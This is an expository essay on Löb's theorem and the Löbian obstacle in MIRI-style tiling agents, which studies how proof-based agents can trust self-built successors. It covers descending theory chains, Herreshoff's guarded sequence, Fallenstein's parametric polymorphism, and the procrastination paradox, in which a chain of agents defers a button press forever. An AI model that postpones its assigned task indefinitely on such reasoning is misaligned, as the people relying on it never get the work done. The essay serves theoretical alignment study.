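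Con(PA) remains unprovable in PA, so the mathematics is not in dispute, but one can dispute whether a selector proof deserves to be called a proof of consistency. One objection is that selector proofs are too easy to find. For any theory T, there is a selector that takes n and checks whether it codes a proof of ⊥ in T. If it doesn't, the selector writes out the check as a proof that n does not code one. If it does, the selector extends that proof of ⊥ to a proof that n does not code one, since everything follows from a contradiction. PA can prove, without assuming that T is consistent, that this selector always succeeds.

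Even PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent has a selector proof of its own consistency in this sense, even though it also proves its own inconsistency. So the existence of a selector proof doesn't by itself show that a theory is trustworthy. Artemov's selector is more informative, because it uses Mostowski's argument and does not exploit a contradiction. But that argument is convincing only to someone who already accepts PA's induction axioms, which are among the axioms whose consistency is in question.

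Selector proofs also give PA no additional self-trust. Artemov points out that they add no new theorems to PA. They give a proof of F(n) for each particular n, and PA could already prove of each particular number that it does not code a proof of ⊥. To get from "for every n, F(n) is provable" to "for every n, F(n)", PA would need to infer F from □F in general.

PA can make this inference for any particular proof. For every number m and sentence A, it proves "if m codes a proof of A, then A". Either m does code a proof of A, in which case PA proves A, or it doesn't, in which case PA refutes the antecedent by a finite computation. Gödel pointed this out in a 1938 lecture, first published in 1995. An agent can therefore justify relying on any proof it can inspect. To rely on proofs it has not seen, it needs the soundness schema, which none of these alternatives supplies.

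## Finding where an agent's trust in its own proofs breaks down

An agent can check a proof it already has, but not one that it or another machine will find later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this situation in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit. Their agent chooses its actions by proving theorems, and one possible action is to build another agent. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that a property "tiles" if agents maintain it over time. Here, the property is taking only actions that are proven to achieve a fixed goal.

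### An agent that acts only on proofs

Let G be the sentence that the goal is achieved. The agent reasons in T, which now also has axioms describing the environment and the machines in it. We use the same letter for an action and for the sentence that the action happens, so b→G means that if b happens, the goal is achieved. The agent follows one rule:

**Perform b only after finding a proof in T of b→G.**

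The model assumes that agents have perfect information about their environment and complete control over it, as Morgan Rogers points out in the LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*. A proof of b→G therefore guarantees success if T is sound. No real machine has such information or control, but the assumption leaves the proofs as the only source of doubt.

When the agent has found a proof of b→G, it performs b. The rule doesn't require the agent to prove first that T is sound, so in this sense it relies on its own proofs from the start.

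Suppose the agent, which we will call the parent, could build a successor with the same axioms, goal and rule, but with more memory and a faster processor. Building the successor is an action, so the parent must first prove that building it will achieve G. This means proving that whatever the successor does will achieve G.

The parent could simulate the successor to find out what it will do, but then the parent would not need a successor. The paper therefore adopts a "Vingean principle", which Nate Soares explains in *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). The principle is that a parent should not have to predict exactly what its successor will do, since a successor it can fully predict is hardly smarter than the parent. The parent may prove general facts about the successor's design, for example that its motors run only when it has a valid proof.

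The successor can also be the agent's own later self. An agent that leaves a decision until tomorrow relies on that later self just as it would rely on a separate machine, because it has not yet seen the proof that tomorrow's decision will depend on.

### From "provable" to "true"

The parent has read the successor's design and wants to show that any action b by the successor achieves G. The natural argument has three lines:

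1. T proves b→□(b→G). By design, the successor performs b only after finding a proof of b→G.
2. T proves □(b→G)→(b→G). If b→G is provable, it is true.
3. T therefore proves b→G. If the successor performs b, the goal is achieved.

The parent would need this for every action the successor might perform. It would also need to know that no harm results if the successor does nothing, which Soares lists as a separate requirement.

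Line 1 requires no trust, because it follows from the successor's program, which the parent can read. But line 1 is only about the successor having found a certain sequence of symbols, whereas line 3 is about what happens in the environment. Getting from line 1 to line 3 requires line 2, which is the instance of the soundness schema for the sentence b→G. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only if T already proves b→G, which is line 3. So the parent can use line 2 only for actions where it could have proved line 3 without it, a limitation called the Löbian obstacle.

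The parent might try to avoid line 2 by considering each possible action separately. For an action that achieves G, it could prove b→G itself, but then it would be doing the work it wanted the successor to do. For a bad action, it could try to prove that the successor won't perform it. It can't do this by proving that the successor will never find a proof of b→G, because that is the sentence ¬□(b→G), and a consistent T can't prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in T. The parent can still exclude a bad action on other grounds, for instance because the successor lacks the necessary parts, but not on the grounds that the successor's rule forbids it.

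### What each theorem blocks

If T proved the whole soundness schema, it would prove the instance for ⊥, which is Con(T). Gödel's second theorem therefore rules out a blanket endorsement of everything T proves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, quoted by Rogers, state the result in this form for every theory at least as strong as PA.

But if the successor has ten possible actions, the parent needs only ten instances of the schema, and the instance for ⊥ is not among them. Rogers's account of the obstacle assumes, for the sake of argument, that the successor might output any formula, but Rogers finds this assumption problematic. The doubt would be reasonable if G2 for T were all we knew. In the two-world model, G2 and all three derivability conditions hold, yet □p→p is a theorem and p is not. G2 for T alone therefore doesn't rule out that □(b→G)→(b→G) is a theorem and b→G is not.

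Löb's theorem rules this out because it applies to each instance separately. Even if the successor's options are reduced from all formulas to ten actions, or to one, the parent has the same problem for every action it has not already proved good.

### Trust as self-proved consistency

G2 does rule out the individual instances if we apply it to extensions of T. We derived Löb's theorem for A by adding ¬A to T. Here A is b→G, so ¬A describes the case that worries the parent, in which the successor does b and the goal G is not achieved. Let U be T with ¬A as an additional axiom.

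As we found for A in general, T proves the trust instance □(b→G)→(b→G) exactly when U proves its own consistency, and by G2 this happens only if T already proves b→G. To trust an unseen proof of b→G, the parent must therefore suppose that the action has failed and prove, from T and that supposition alone, that the two are consistent. It can do this only if they are inconsistent.

We can also reverse the argument to find what the parent cannot rule out. Suppose T does not prove b→G. Then U is consistent and does not prove ¬□(b→G). So T is consistent with b→G being provable, the successor performing b, and the goal failing anyway.

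This story should not worry us much if T is sound. Every proof that a real successor finds has an ordinary number as its code and can be checked line by line in T. When b→G is not provable, the story is true only in structures with nonstandard numbers. The parent has no axiom that excludes these structures, so it has to allow for a successor that acts on a proof no machine could write down.

### Writing 3 and 5

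For example, let G be the claim that two registers hold numbers with sum 8 and product 12. T can prove by calculation that writing 2 and 6 achieves this. Let c be the action of writing 3 and 5, which have the right sum but a product of 15. T also proves c→¬G by calculation.

Suppose that T nevertheless proved the trust instance for c.

1. T proves □(c→G)→(c→G). This is the assumption.
2. By Löb's theorem, T proves c→G.
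3. The successor's rule therefore permits c.
4. By arithmetic, T proves c→¬G.
5. By lines 2 and 4, T proves ¬c.

So T would prove c→G, which permits the successor to write 3 and 5, and would also prove that the successor will not write them (¬c). This is not yet a contradiction in T, because c→G is true whenever c is false. But if the successor did write 3 and 5, a proof in T could trace the steps of the successor's program and establish c. T would then prove both c and ¬c.

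The example shows why the parent's request is hard to grant. To prove that every action by the successor achieves G, the parent has to prove c→G, among other things. This conditional is true if the successor is well-behaved, because it then never writes 3 and 5. But the successor also searches for a proof of c→G, and is allowed to perform c if it finds one. A proof in T that the successor will avoid c would yield a proof of c→G, and so remove the restriction that was supposed to make the successor avoid c.

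Suppose that c is the only action available, and that the successor performs it exactly when it finds a proof of c→G. T then proves c↔□(c→G). Since T also proves c→¬G, it proves that c→G is equivalent to ¬c, and so

T proves ¬c↔¬□¬c.

The sentence "the successor will not write 3 and 5" is equivalent to its own unprovability, so it is a Gödel sentence. Every Gödel sentence is equivalent in T to Con(T), so this successor writes 3 and 5 if and only if T is inconsistent. We can be as confident that it will leave the registers alone as we are that T is consistent, but the parent can't prove it. Here G2 for T is enough to show that the parent can't, without Löb's theorem.

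Other actions need the more general result. Let d be the action of writing 2 and 6, then searching forever for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and spoiling the registers if one is found. Whether d achieves G depends on Goldbach's conjecture. T can't prove "if T proves d→G, then d→G is true" unless it already proves d→G. In this case, the theory U is T plus the axiom that d happens and Goldbach's conjecture is false.

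### Successors with weaker axioms

Löb's theorem applies when the box expresses provability in the same theory that proves the implication. The obvious response is to give the successor a different theory. Let S be the successor's theory, again containing PA, and suppose T proves □_S A→A for every A. The parent can then carry out the three-line argument with □_S in place of □.

However, S must be strictly weaker than T. If S proves A, the proof can be checked in T, so T proves □_S A and hence A. T therefore proves everything that S does. T also proves Con(S), from the instance for ⊥, while S does not prove Con(S) if S is consistent.

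We can build theories that stand in this relation by starting at the bottom. Let T+1 be T with the following axiom for every formula F(x):

For every number n, if T proves F(n), then F(n).

This version of the soundness schema allows a variable inside the box. It includes the original schema, since F need not contain x. T+2 adds the corresponding axioms about T+1, T+3 adds those about T+2, and so on. T+ω has the axioms of all these theories. (The number marks a level, whereas B in T+B is an added sentence.) If T is sound, so is each of these theories.

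An agent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T. That successor can't approve another one that uses T, so the chain ends unless it moves to a theory weaker than T. An agent that starts with T+5 can make five handovers before reaching T. Soares compares this limited supply of trust to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens as cells divide.

An agent that starts with T+ω can trust a successor with T+n for any finite n, but not one with T+ω. It therefore has to choose a particular n, and if it chooses a million, there are a million more handovers before the chain reaches T. The levels can continue beyond ω, numbered by larger ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. But every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so a chain that steps down through these levels always ends, however high it starts. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions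 that avoid the descent, each with its own drawbacks.

### What a weaker successor can't do

Each successor can prove less than its parent. This is a more immediate problem than the chain being finite, since a long chain might seem good enough in practice. Goodstein sequences provide an example of the difference in what PA and PA+1 can prove.

To form a Goodstein sequence, we write a number in base 2, with its exponents, their exponents and so on also in base 2. We then replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1. We write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 by 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 3, we get 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, we get 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the numbers keep growing for a very long time, but the sequence eventually reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence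 reaches 0.

For each particular starting number, PA can prove that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA can't prove the general statement. PA+1 can prove it, because PA proves that, for every n, PA has a proof that the sequence from n reaches 0, and the axioms of PA+1 let us drop "PA has a proof that", which leaves Goodstein's theorem.

Soares illustrates the same gap with the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a tree-like monster that grows new ones. For each height, PA proves that every strategy beats every hydra of that height, but it doesn't prove this for all heights at once. According to Soares, PA+1 can do so because it proves that PA is consistent. Goodstein's theorem shows that the consistency of PA isn't quite enough.

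If PA+Con(PA) proved Goodstein's theorem, PA would prove that, for every n, either the Goodstein sequence starting at n reaches 0 or some number codes a proof of ⊥ in PA. A program could search for either, and PA would prove that it halts for every n. Since PA has no proof of ⊥, the program would always end by finding the length of the sequence. But these lengths grow faster than the output of any program that PA proves to halt on every input, so PA+Con(PA) does not prove the theorem.

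The original soundness schema for PA doesn't prove it either. Each instance □A→A follows from A if PA proves A, and from the true sentence ¬□A if PA doesn't. Like Con(PA), ¬□A only states that no number codes a certain proof, so the same argument applies. The extra strength of PA+1 comes from the axioms with a variable inside the box.

The difference could matter to an agent if achieving G requires starting a machine that will receive some number, run through its Goodstein sequence, and open a valve when the sequence reaches 0. A parent with PA+1 can prove that the valve will open whatever the number is, so it starts the machine. A successor with PA could prove this for any particular number if it knew which one was coming, but it can't prove it for all numbers, so without that knowledge it doesn't start the machine. The parent built the successor to be more capable, but had to give it weaker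 axioms, so the successor won't take some actions that the parent would have taken.

### Whether the obstacle depends on a definition of trust

Löb's theorem limits which machines an agent with this particular rule can approve, not what a machine can physically build, and a designer is free to choose another rule. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that the theorem will prevent anyone from building AI. Still, the proof-based rule is a natural first attempt at a machine that modifies itself safely, and an agent that uses it can't approve an exact copy of itself. Looking back in 2025, Demski and colleagues wrote that work on such agents "faced serious obstacles due to Löb's Theorem".

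Rogers accepts the mathematics but denies that it creates an obstacle. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it proves that the other's conclusions will be true. By this definition no agent trusts itself, although every agent acts on its own reasoning. Rogers takes this as a sign that the definition is wrong.

Rogers's positive argument starts from the fact that symbols have no meaning of their own. Whether an agent's proofs are right about the world depends on what its symbols refer to, which symbol manipulation alone can't settle. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling may reason without a mistake and still be wrong about what its opponent can do. This point doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. According to Rogers, any agent that acts on its proofs must therefore already believe that its logic is sound, and this belief lies outside the logic. The agent should treat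 the belief as a hypothesis and revise it if its conclusions turn out false. But while it holds the belief, it has as much reason to accept a proof in T from another machine as one it found itself.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, asked under the post what the agent does with this belief. One possibility is that it becomes an axiom. Rogers had written that adding such an axiom would automatically make the logic inconsistent, but Demski pointed out that this depends on what the axiom covers. Adding "T is sound" is harmless and leads to a theory like T+1, while adding "T together with this axiom is sound" makes the new theory inconsistent, because it would then prove its own consistency. Rogers agreed. But an agent with the harmless axiom can only trust machines that use T, not machines that share its new axiom, so it can't trust itself.

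Demski objected that if the belief instead stays out of the agent's reasoning, the agent behaves exactly like the one in the paper and still won't build the successor.

Rogers answered that the successor's beliefs are irrelevant. Both agents may hold the additional belief, but they accept only proofs in T. The successor's other beliefs could even be inconsistent, provided that every proof it delivers is a valid proof in T. Demski objected that this changes the subject, because trusting a machine means relying on it for important tasks, and a parent that can act only on proofs in T still has no proof that building the successor is a good idea. Demski later conceded that it had been a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, and noted that the original paper says only that Löb's theorem "naively" seems to present one.

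Much of the disagreement depends on whether the parent sees the proofs. If it does, Rogers is right, because the parent can check a proof from any source and then accept it. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a parent could gain a great deal from a successor that submits its proofs for inspection. A later commenter on the post suggested enclosing the successor in a verifier, and repeating this for further successors. But if the successor must act after the parent is gone, the parent has to approve the verifier's decisions in advance. The parent is then relying on unseen proofs again, and it needs line 2 to show that they lead to G.

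The parent also wouldn't need line 2 if its designers changed its rule. A commenter on Soares's walkthrough proposed that the successor should act only on proofs in T that its actions are safe, and should build only machines with the same restrictions. The designers could then let the parent build any such machine without proving that doing so achieves G. If T is sound, we can see from outside that this is safe, because every action in the chain, apart from building the next machine, rests on a true conclusion.

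The commenter also noted the drawback that no machine in the chain could ever improve its logic. The rule would exclude even trivial changes, such as a successor that performs b after finding a proof of □(b→G) instead of a proof of b→G. If T is sound, this successor is just as safe, because □(b→G) is then true, so b→G is provable in T and therefore true. But the new clause doesn't cover such machines, and T can't prove in general that their actions achieve G. The parent would have to reject this successor while approving an exact copy of itself, only because its designers had put the copy on the list.

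## Keeping proof-based trust along a chain of successors

A parent that may build only the machines on its designers' list never has to prove anything about them, but it can't accept a good machine that the designers left out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the parent to do the proving itself, for any number of generations. Here, one theory trusts another if it proves every instance of the other's soundness schema, including the instances with a variable inside the box. For example, T+5 trusts T+4, but a chain that starts at T+5 runs out after five handovers.

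### Four demands

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper makes four demands of a better solution:

- Trust should never sink below T. However often the agent hands over, the successor should still accept everything T proves, and its parent should still be able to trust it.
- Belief in general statements should cohere with belief in their instances. If the agent proves that it would prove F(n) for every number n, it should also accept "for every n, F(n)". PA falls short of this with Goodstein's theorem.
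- The agent should trust its own program. If it reads its own code and considers whether to go on running it, it should be able to approve.
- The agent should trust an outside system that runs the same proofs as much as it trusts itself. A theorem is no less reliable because the machine that found it is in the next room.

Löb's theorem rules out meeting all four demands in full, so every proposal has to weaken at least one. The machine in the next room uses the agent's own theory, so to trust it completely the agent would have to prove the soundness schema for that theory within the theory itself, and a theory that proves its own soundness schema is inconsistent.

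### Three attempts that fail

The successor has a proof of b→G, while the parent needs b→G itself, so one might rewrite the rule to accept either. By the diagonal lemma, there is for each action b a sentence K for which

T proves K↔((b→G) or □K).

The new rule permits b after a proof of K. A parent can now approve a successor with the same rule, because □K implies K by construction. But the same implication makes the rule worthless. T proves □K→K, so by Löb's theorem it proves K, whatever b is. The rule therefore permits writing 3 and 5 into the registers as well as 2 and 6. If an action happens and fails, b→G is false, so K reduces to □K. K is then a Henkin sentence, one equivalent to its own provability, and T proves such sentences regardless of the goal.

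Another idea is to use an infinite sequence of theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, each of which contains PA and has the soundness schema of the next one as axioms. This would let an agent hand over for ever, but all the theories are inconsistent. To see why, let B be the sentence "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent".

1. Reason in PA+B, and take an n for which Sₙ is consistent.
2. Sₙ contains PA and proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves B. It therefore proves everything that PA+B does.
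3. Since Sₙ is consistent, PA+B is consistent too.
4. So PA+B proves its own consistency. By G2 it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.
5. S₀ contains PA, so it proves that S₁ is inconsistent. It also proves that S₁ is consistent, so S₀ is itself inconsistent. The same goes for every other Sₙ.

Line 2 works because PA can prove that every theory in the sequence trusts the next.

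*Vingean Reflection*, a forum summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, illustrates a third idea with an agent that is short of memory. The agent proves a difficult sentence A and writes it in a notebook. When it needs A again a week later, it can infer from the notebook that it must have proved A, so it has □A, but it can't get from □A to A without finding the proof again. Nik Weaver proposed that the agent should act on □A, □□A and so on, with any number of boxes, just as it would act on A.

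This changes what the agent acts on but not what it proves. Turning it into a rule of inference would make the system inconsistent. Suppose a system may infer A from □A, where □ expresses provability in that same system. The system can prove that it has this rule, so it proves □□⊥→□⊥. By Löb's theorem it proves □⊥, and the rule then gives ⊥.

Weaver's version avoids this and deals with the notebook, but it can't be repeated from one agent to the next. Suppose the agent watches a copy of itself choose b. It can prove that the copy had a proof of b→G with some number of boxes in front, but it can't prove what the number was. The sentence "For some k, there is a proof with k boxes" doesn't have the form that the rule accepts. We could extend the rule to accept such sentences, but the copy would then have the extended rule too, and the rule would again not cover the agent's conclusion about the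 copy.

### The guarded sequence

Herreshoff found a way to keep the infinite sequence and avoid the inconsistency, which *Vingean Reflection* calls "Marcello's Waterfall". It uses ZF, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics that is much stronger than PA. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of ⊥ in ZF". The theory T−n has the axioms of T and, for every formula F(x), the axiom

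ψ(n) → for every number m, if T−(n+1) proves F(m), then F(m).

T−0 refers to T−1, T−1 refers to T−2, and so on without end, but the diagonal lemma lets us define the whole sequence with one formula.

If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and T can check it for any particular n by calculation. So T−n proves ψ(n), and therefore trusts T−(n+1). An agent with T−0 can approve a successor with T−1, which can approve one with T−2, and so on forever. Unlike with the unguarded sequence, PA cannot prove that every theory trusts the next. It can verify each link separately, but to verify all of them at once in this way it would need the consistency of ZF.

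The proof that T−0 is consistent is indirect. Take T to be PA.

1. Reason in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then there is a least number n that codes a proof of ⊥ in ZF.
2. For this n the guard ψ(n) is false, so the added axioms of T−n hold trivially, and T−n proves no more than PA.
3. T−(n−1) is then equivalent to PA+1, T−(n−2) to PA+2, and so on up to T−0, which is equivalent to PA+n.
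4. ZF proves that all these theories are sound, so T−0 is consistent.
5. ZF has now proved "if ZF is inconsistent, T−0 is consistent". By contraposition, it proves "if T−0 is inconsistent, ZF is consistent".
6. Step outside ZF, and suppose that T−0 really is inconsistent. ZF can check the proof of ⊥, so by line 5 it proves its own consistency. By G2, ZF is inconsistent.

So if ZF is consistent, T−0 is too. The later theories are then also consistent, because if T−(n+1) were inconsistent, T−n would prove both that T−(n+1) is inconsistent and that it is consistent.

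We get only consistency. Let I be the sentence "ZF is inconsistent", and let L be "for every n, T−n proves I". In the following argument, □ expresses provability in PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves L. Every T−n contains PA, so T−n also proves L, and in particular it proves that T−(n+1) proves I.
2. By its added axiom for I, T−n proves ψ(n)→I.
3. T−n also proves ¬ψ(n)→I, because if n codes a proof of ⊥ in ZF, then ZF is inconsistent.
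4. So T−n proves I. Since n was arbitrary, L is true.
5. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L→L. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.

PA is sound, so L is true, and every theory in the sequence proves the statement "ZF is inconsistent". If ZF is consistent, that statement is false.

The guarded sequence meets the demand that trust never sink below T. Each theory in it also proves Goodstein's theorem, since it trusts a theory that contains PA. But the sequence fails the demand about general statements, because T−0 proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, even though it proves of each particular number that it does not. The sequence also fails the other two demands. T−0 trusts T−1 but not T−0, so an agent that uses T−0 has to rewrite itself before it can rely on its own later decisions, and it can't rely on an outside machine that uses T−0.

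### The procrastination paradox

The kind of trust that leads to a false theorem about set theory can also make an agent fail at a simple practical task, as Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a default action and a component, the suggester, that looks for alternatives. The agent takes an alternative only if the suggester supplies a proof that the alternative's expected utility is at least as high as the default's.

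The agent's goal is to have a certain button pressed, no matter when. By default, it presses the button now. If it does nothing instead, the same program faces the same choice at the next step. The suggester can prove that waiting is as good as pressing. If the agent waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again still leads to a press. Whatever it has proved is true, so the button gets pressed in either case. The agent accepts this proof and waits. The same proof is available at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

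The argument depends on the words "what it has proved is true". A single theory that trusts itself is inconsistent, so we already know that something must go wrong there. The guarded sequence is consistent, but the argument works there too. If the agent uses T−n at step n, every agent in the chain waits because T−n trusts T−(n+1), and T−0 proves that one of them will press the button although none does.

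The false theorem about ZF explains how T−0 can be wrong about the button without contradicting itself. The guard fails at any step n that codes a contradiction in ZF, so the agent at that step can't trust the next one and has to press the button. T−0 proves that such a step exists. But T−0's axioms are true only in structures with nonstandard numbers, where the step is a nonstandard number that no real agent reaches.

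No other guard would help, according to a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which Yudkowsky calls the Procrastination Theorem in *The Procrastination Paradox*. If each theory in an infinite sequence contains PA and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models, so none of them is true of the standard natural numbers.

An agent that uses ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) at every step can't prove that what it later proves will be true, so the suggester's argument fails, and the agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. A way round the obstacle therefore has to let the parent approve good successors without letting it wait for ever.

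The paradox can also arise without formal proofs. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, restates it with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that some later agent will press it. The oracle's answers are consistent only if, for every step, it gives probability 1 to a press at that step or later. Consistency doesn't require any particular agent to press the button, so the oracle can give probability 1 to a press that never happens.

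A commenter under that post compared the mistake to an induction without a base case, in which each step passes the claim on to the next but nothing establishes it. Another doubted that the paradox matters, since real chains of agents are finite. The paradox is indeed harmless when the last step is known, because the last agent has no successor to wait for and presses the button, so the earlier ones were right to wait. The same commenter suggested that we should still worry about a formal system that gets the infinite case wrong, because any human sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it immediately. I think this is the better reason to take the paradox seriously, since designers would be relying on the formal system in cases where the mistake is harder to see.

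### How much trust a sound chain allows

Logicians have since located the limit more precisely. A Σ₂ sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y, F(x, y)", where F can be checked mechanically. A theory is Σ₂-sound if every Σ₂ sentence it proves is true. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that there is no computable sequence of Σ₂-sound theories in which each theory proves the Σ₂-soundness of the next. The result covers all theories that contain a certain weak fragment of PA. For theories containing PA itself, we can prove it by extending the argument against the unguarded sequence. Let D be the sentence "a sequence of this kind exists".

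1. Reason in PA+D, and take such a chain. Let E be the sentence that each theory in it proves the next one Σ₂-sound.
2. E has the form "for every n there is a proof", so its negation is a Σ₂ sentence. The first theory is Σ₂-sound and E is true, so the first theory does not refute E, and we can add E to it without inconsistency.
3. The enlarged theory proves that the second theory is Σ₂-sound and that the chain continues in the same way from there. So it proves D.
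4. It therefore proves everything that PA+D does, so PA+D is consistent.
5. PA+D has now proved its own consistency. By G2 it is inconsistent, and so PA refutes D.

For theories that also deal with sets of numbers, *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) rules out even chains that no program could list, provided that the theories are sound for statements about all sets of numbers and each proves this of the next. For Σ₂-soundness, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* left open whether there is a chain that a program can list only by repeatedly revising its guesses. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) takes up such questions and points out a difficulty in stating them. If the list is computable, the theories can prove which theory comes next. If it is not, it is unclear what it means for them to prove something about "the next" one. This difficulty matters less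 for a machine that builds its successor by following a program, because the machine has access to the successor's axioms.

Chains with weaker trust do exist. A Σ₁ sentence asserts only that some mechanical search succeeds. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* gives a computable sequence of Σ₁-sound theories, each of which proves the Σ₁-soundness of the next. "An agent presses the button at some step" is a Σ₁ sentence, so if an agent in this chain waits because it has proved that a later agent will press the button, one of them does press it.

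An even simpler chain came out of a MIRI workshop in December 2013, and is the work of Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, keeps Herreshoff's guard but asks for less behind it. Let Cₙ be PA with one additional axiom:

if n does not code a proof of ⊥ in ZFC, then Cₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The indirect proof for the guarded sequence also shows that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. Here soundness follows immediately, because the axiom added to Cₙ states only that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is true.

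This gives the parent enough trust for some goals. Suppose Cₙ₊₁ proves a false statement of the form "for every x, F(x)", where F can be checked mechanically. Then PA can verify a counterexample, so Cₙ₊₁ also refutes the statement and is inconsistent. Since Cₙ proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent, it also proves that every statement of this form provable in Cₙ₊₁ is true.

Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". In a computable world, one can check whether the world still exists at time t, and the goal is for it to exist at every t. The claim that an agent eventually presses the button has a different form, because it says that there is a time when this happens rather than that something holds at every time. Cₙ can't use the consistency of Cₙ₊₁ to trust such a claim, so the suggester's argument fails, and *Vingean Reflection* counts this sequence among those that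 escape the paradox.

Fallenstein and Soares found that some goals involving expected utility also have the right form, if later rewards count for less and their total is bounded. To show that one action is at least as good as another, the agent can compare the rewards over finite stretches of time, allowing for the most that could still come afterwards. Each comparison is a finite calculation, and the claim is that they all hold.

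Each theory in this sequence proves slightly less than the one before, since Cₙ proves the consistency of Cₙ₊₁ and Cₙ₊₁ does not. But proof theorists measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and since ordinals can't keep decreasing, all the Cₙ have the same strength by this measure from some point on. Fallenstein conjectured that they have the strength of PA from the start. No theory in the sequence is weaker than PA, and none proves anything false. The sequence still doesn't let an agent trust its own program, because the agent must move from Cₙ to Cₙ₊₁ at every handover.

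### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein also found a construction in which parent and successor use exactly the same theory. It adds a new constant, κ, to the language of T. This stands for some natural number, but the axioms don't settle which. Let A(κ) be a sentence that may mention κ, and let A(κ−1) be the same sentence about the next smaller number. The theory Tκ has the axioms of T and, for every such sentence,

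κ>0 → (□A(κ)→A(κ−1)),

where □ expresses provability in Tκ itself. As in T+1, we also allow a variable inside the box. So Tκ trusts its own theorems, but only after lowering κ by one.

If T is sound, every theorem of Tκ is true whichever number κ stands for. We can show this by induction:

- If κ is 0, the condition κ>0 is false, so the added axioms are trivially true. All the theorems are therefore true for κ=0.
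- If all the theorems are true for κ=k, then the added axioms are true for κ=k+1, because they require only that the theorems of Tκ hold for the next smaller number, which is k. All the theorems are therefore true for κ=k+1.

Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the axiom is not an instance of □A→A. When A mentions κ, the sentence outside the box differs from the one inside it. When A doesn't mention κ, the axiom gives □A→A only under the condition κ>0. For example, taking A = ⊥, Tκ proves κ>0→Con(Tκ). If Tκ could also prove κ>0, it would prove its own consistency, but it can't prove κ>0 because its axioms allow κ to be 0.

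An agent with this theory acts only after proving in Tκ that nothing will go wrong in the next κ steps. Let κ be 2, and suppose the parent acts at time 0 by building a successor, which acts at time 1.

1. The parent has to show that steps 1 and 2 are safe.
2. It checks step 1 directly, since that depends only on what it does itself.
3. The successor will act only after proving that the κ steps following time 1 are safe. With κ=2, these are steps 2 and 3.
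4. The parent can use the successor's conclusion only with κ lowered to 1. This gives it the safety of step 2 but not of step 3.
5. From lines 2 and 4, the parent has steps 1 and 2, which is all it needed.

The successor then covers step 3 by relying on its own successor in the same way, and so on down the chain. Each handover loses one step of trust, but the parent started one step earlier, so it needed one step less.

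The parent has to give a single proof that works for every value of κ, including 0, when there are no steps to cover, because it doesn't know that κ is 2. Since Tκ is sound for every value, we can see from outside that the action is safe for any number of steps, and therefore forever.

The case κ=0 also prevents procrastination. Suppose the agent has to prove that someone will press the button either now or within the next κ steps. If κ is positive, the agent could leave this to its successor, but if κ is 0, someone must press the button now. The agent can't rule out κ=0, so it can't justify waiting. This is the base case that the suggester's argument lacked.

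Trust in Tκ doesn't diminish with each successor, and an agent can approve its own program for later use. *Vingean Reflection* uses this ability as a test, which it calls the AI suicide problem. Most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future. An agent with Tκ passes the test, while an agent with the guarded sequence has to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code. Yudkowsky objected that the Tκ agent passes only in a technical sense, since it trusts later versions of itself only because they are later.

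Tκ meets the demand about general statements better than the guarded sequence does. It proves that if κ>0, then Goodstein's theorem holds. An agent with a safety goal has nothing to prove when κ=0, so it can use the theorem freely.

The agent cannot trust an outside system as much as it trusts itself, as *Vingean Reflection* shows with the imitation problem. The agent faces a hard decision and sees that an exact copy, in the same situation, has settled on an action. It would like to save time by copying that action. The copy has proved that the action is safe for κ steps, but the agent can conclude only that it is safe for κ−1 steps, one fewer than it needs, so it can trust the copy's decisions about tomorrow but not about what to do now.

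This may not be a defect. A commenter imagined a reliable predictor telling the agent which action it is about to take. If the agent knows that it takes only safe actions, it could conclude that the predicted action is safe and take it, whatever action the predictor named. The summary's author replied that the copy must have reached its decision without imitating anyone. So the fourth demand must be restricted to cases where some machine has actually done the checking.

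### Later results on self-modifying agents

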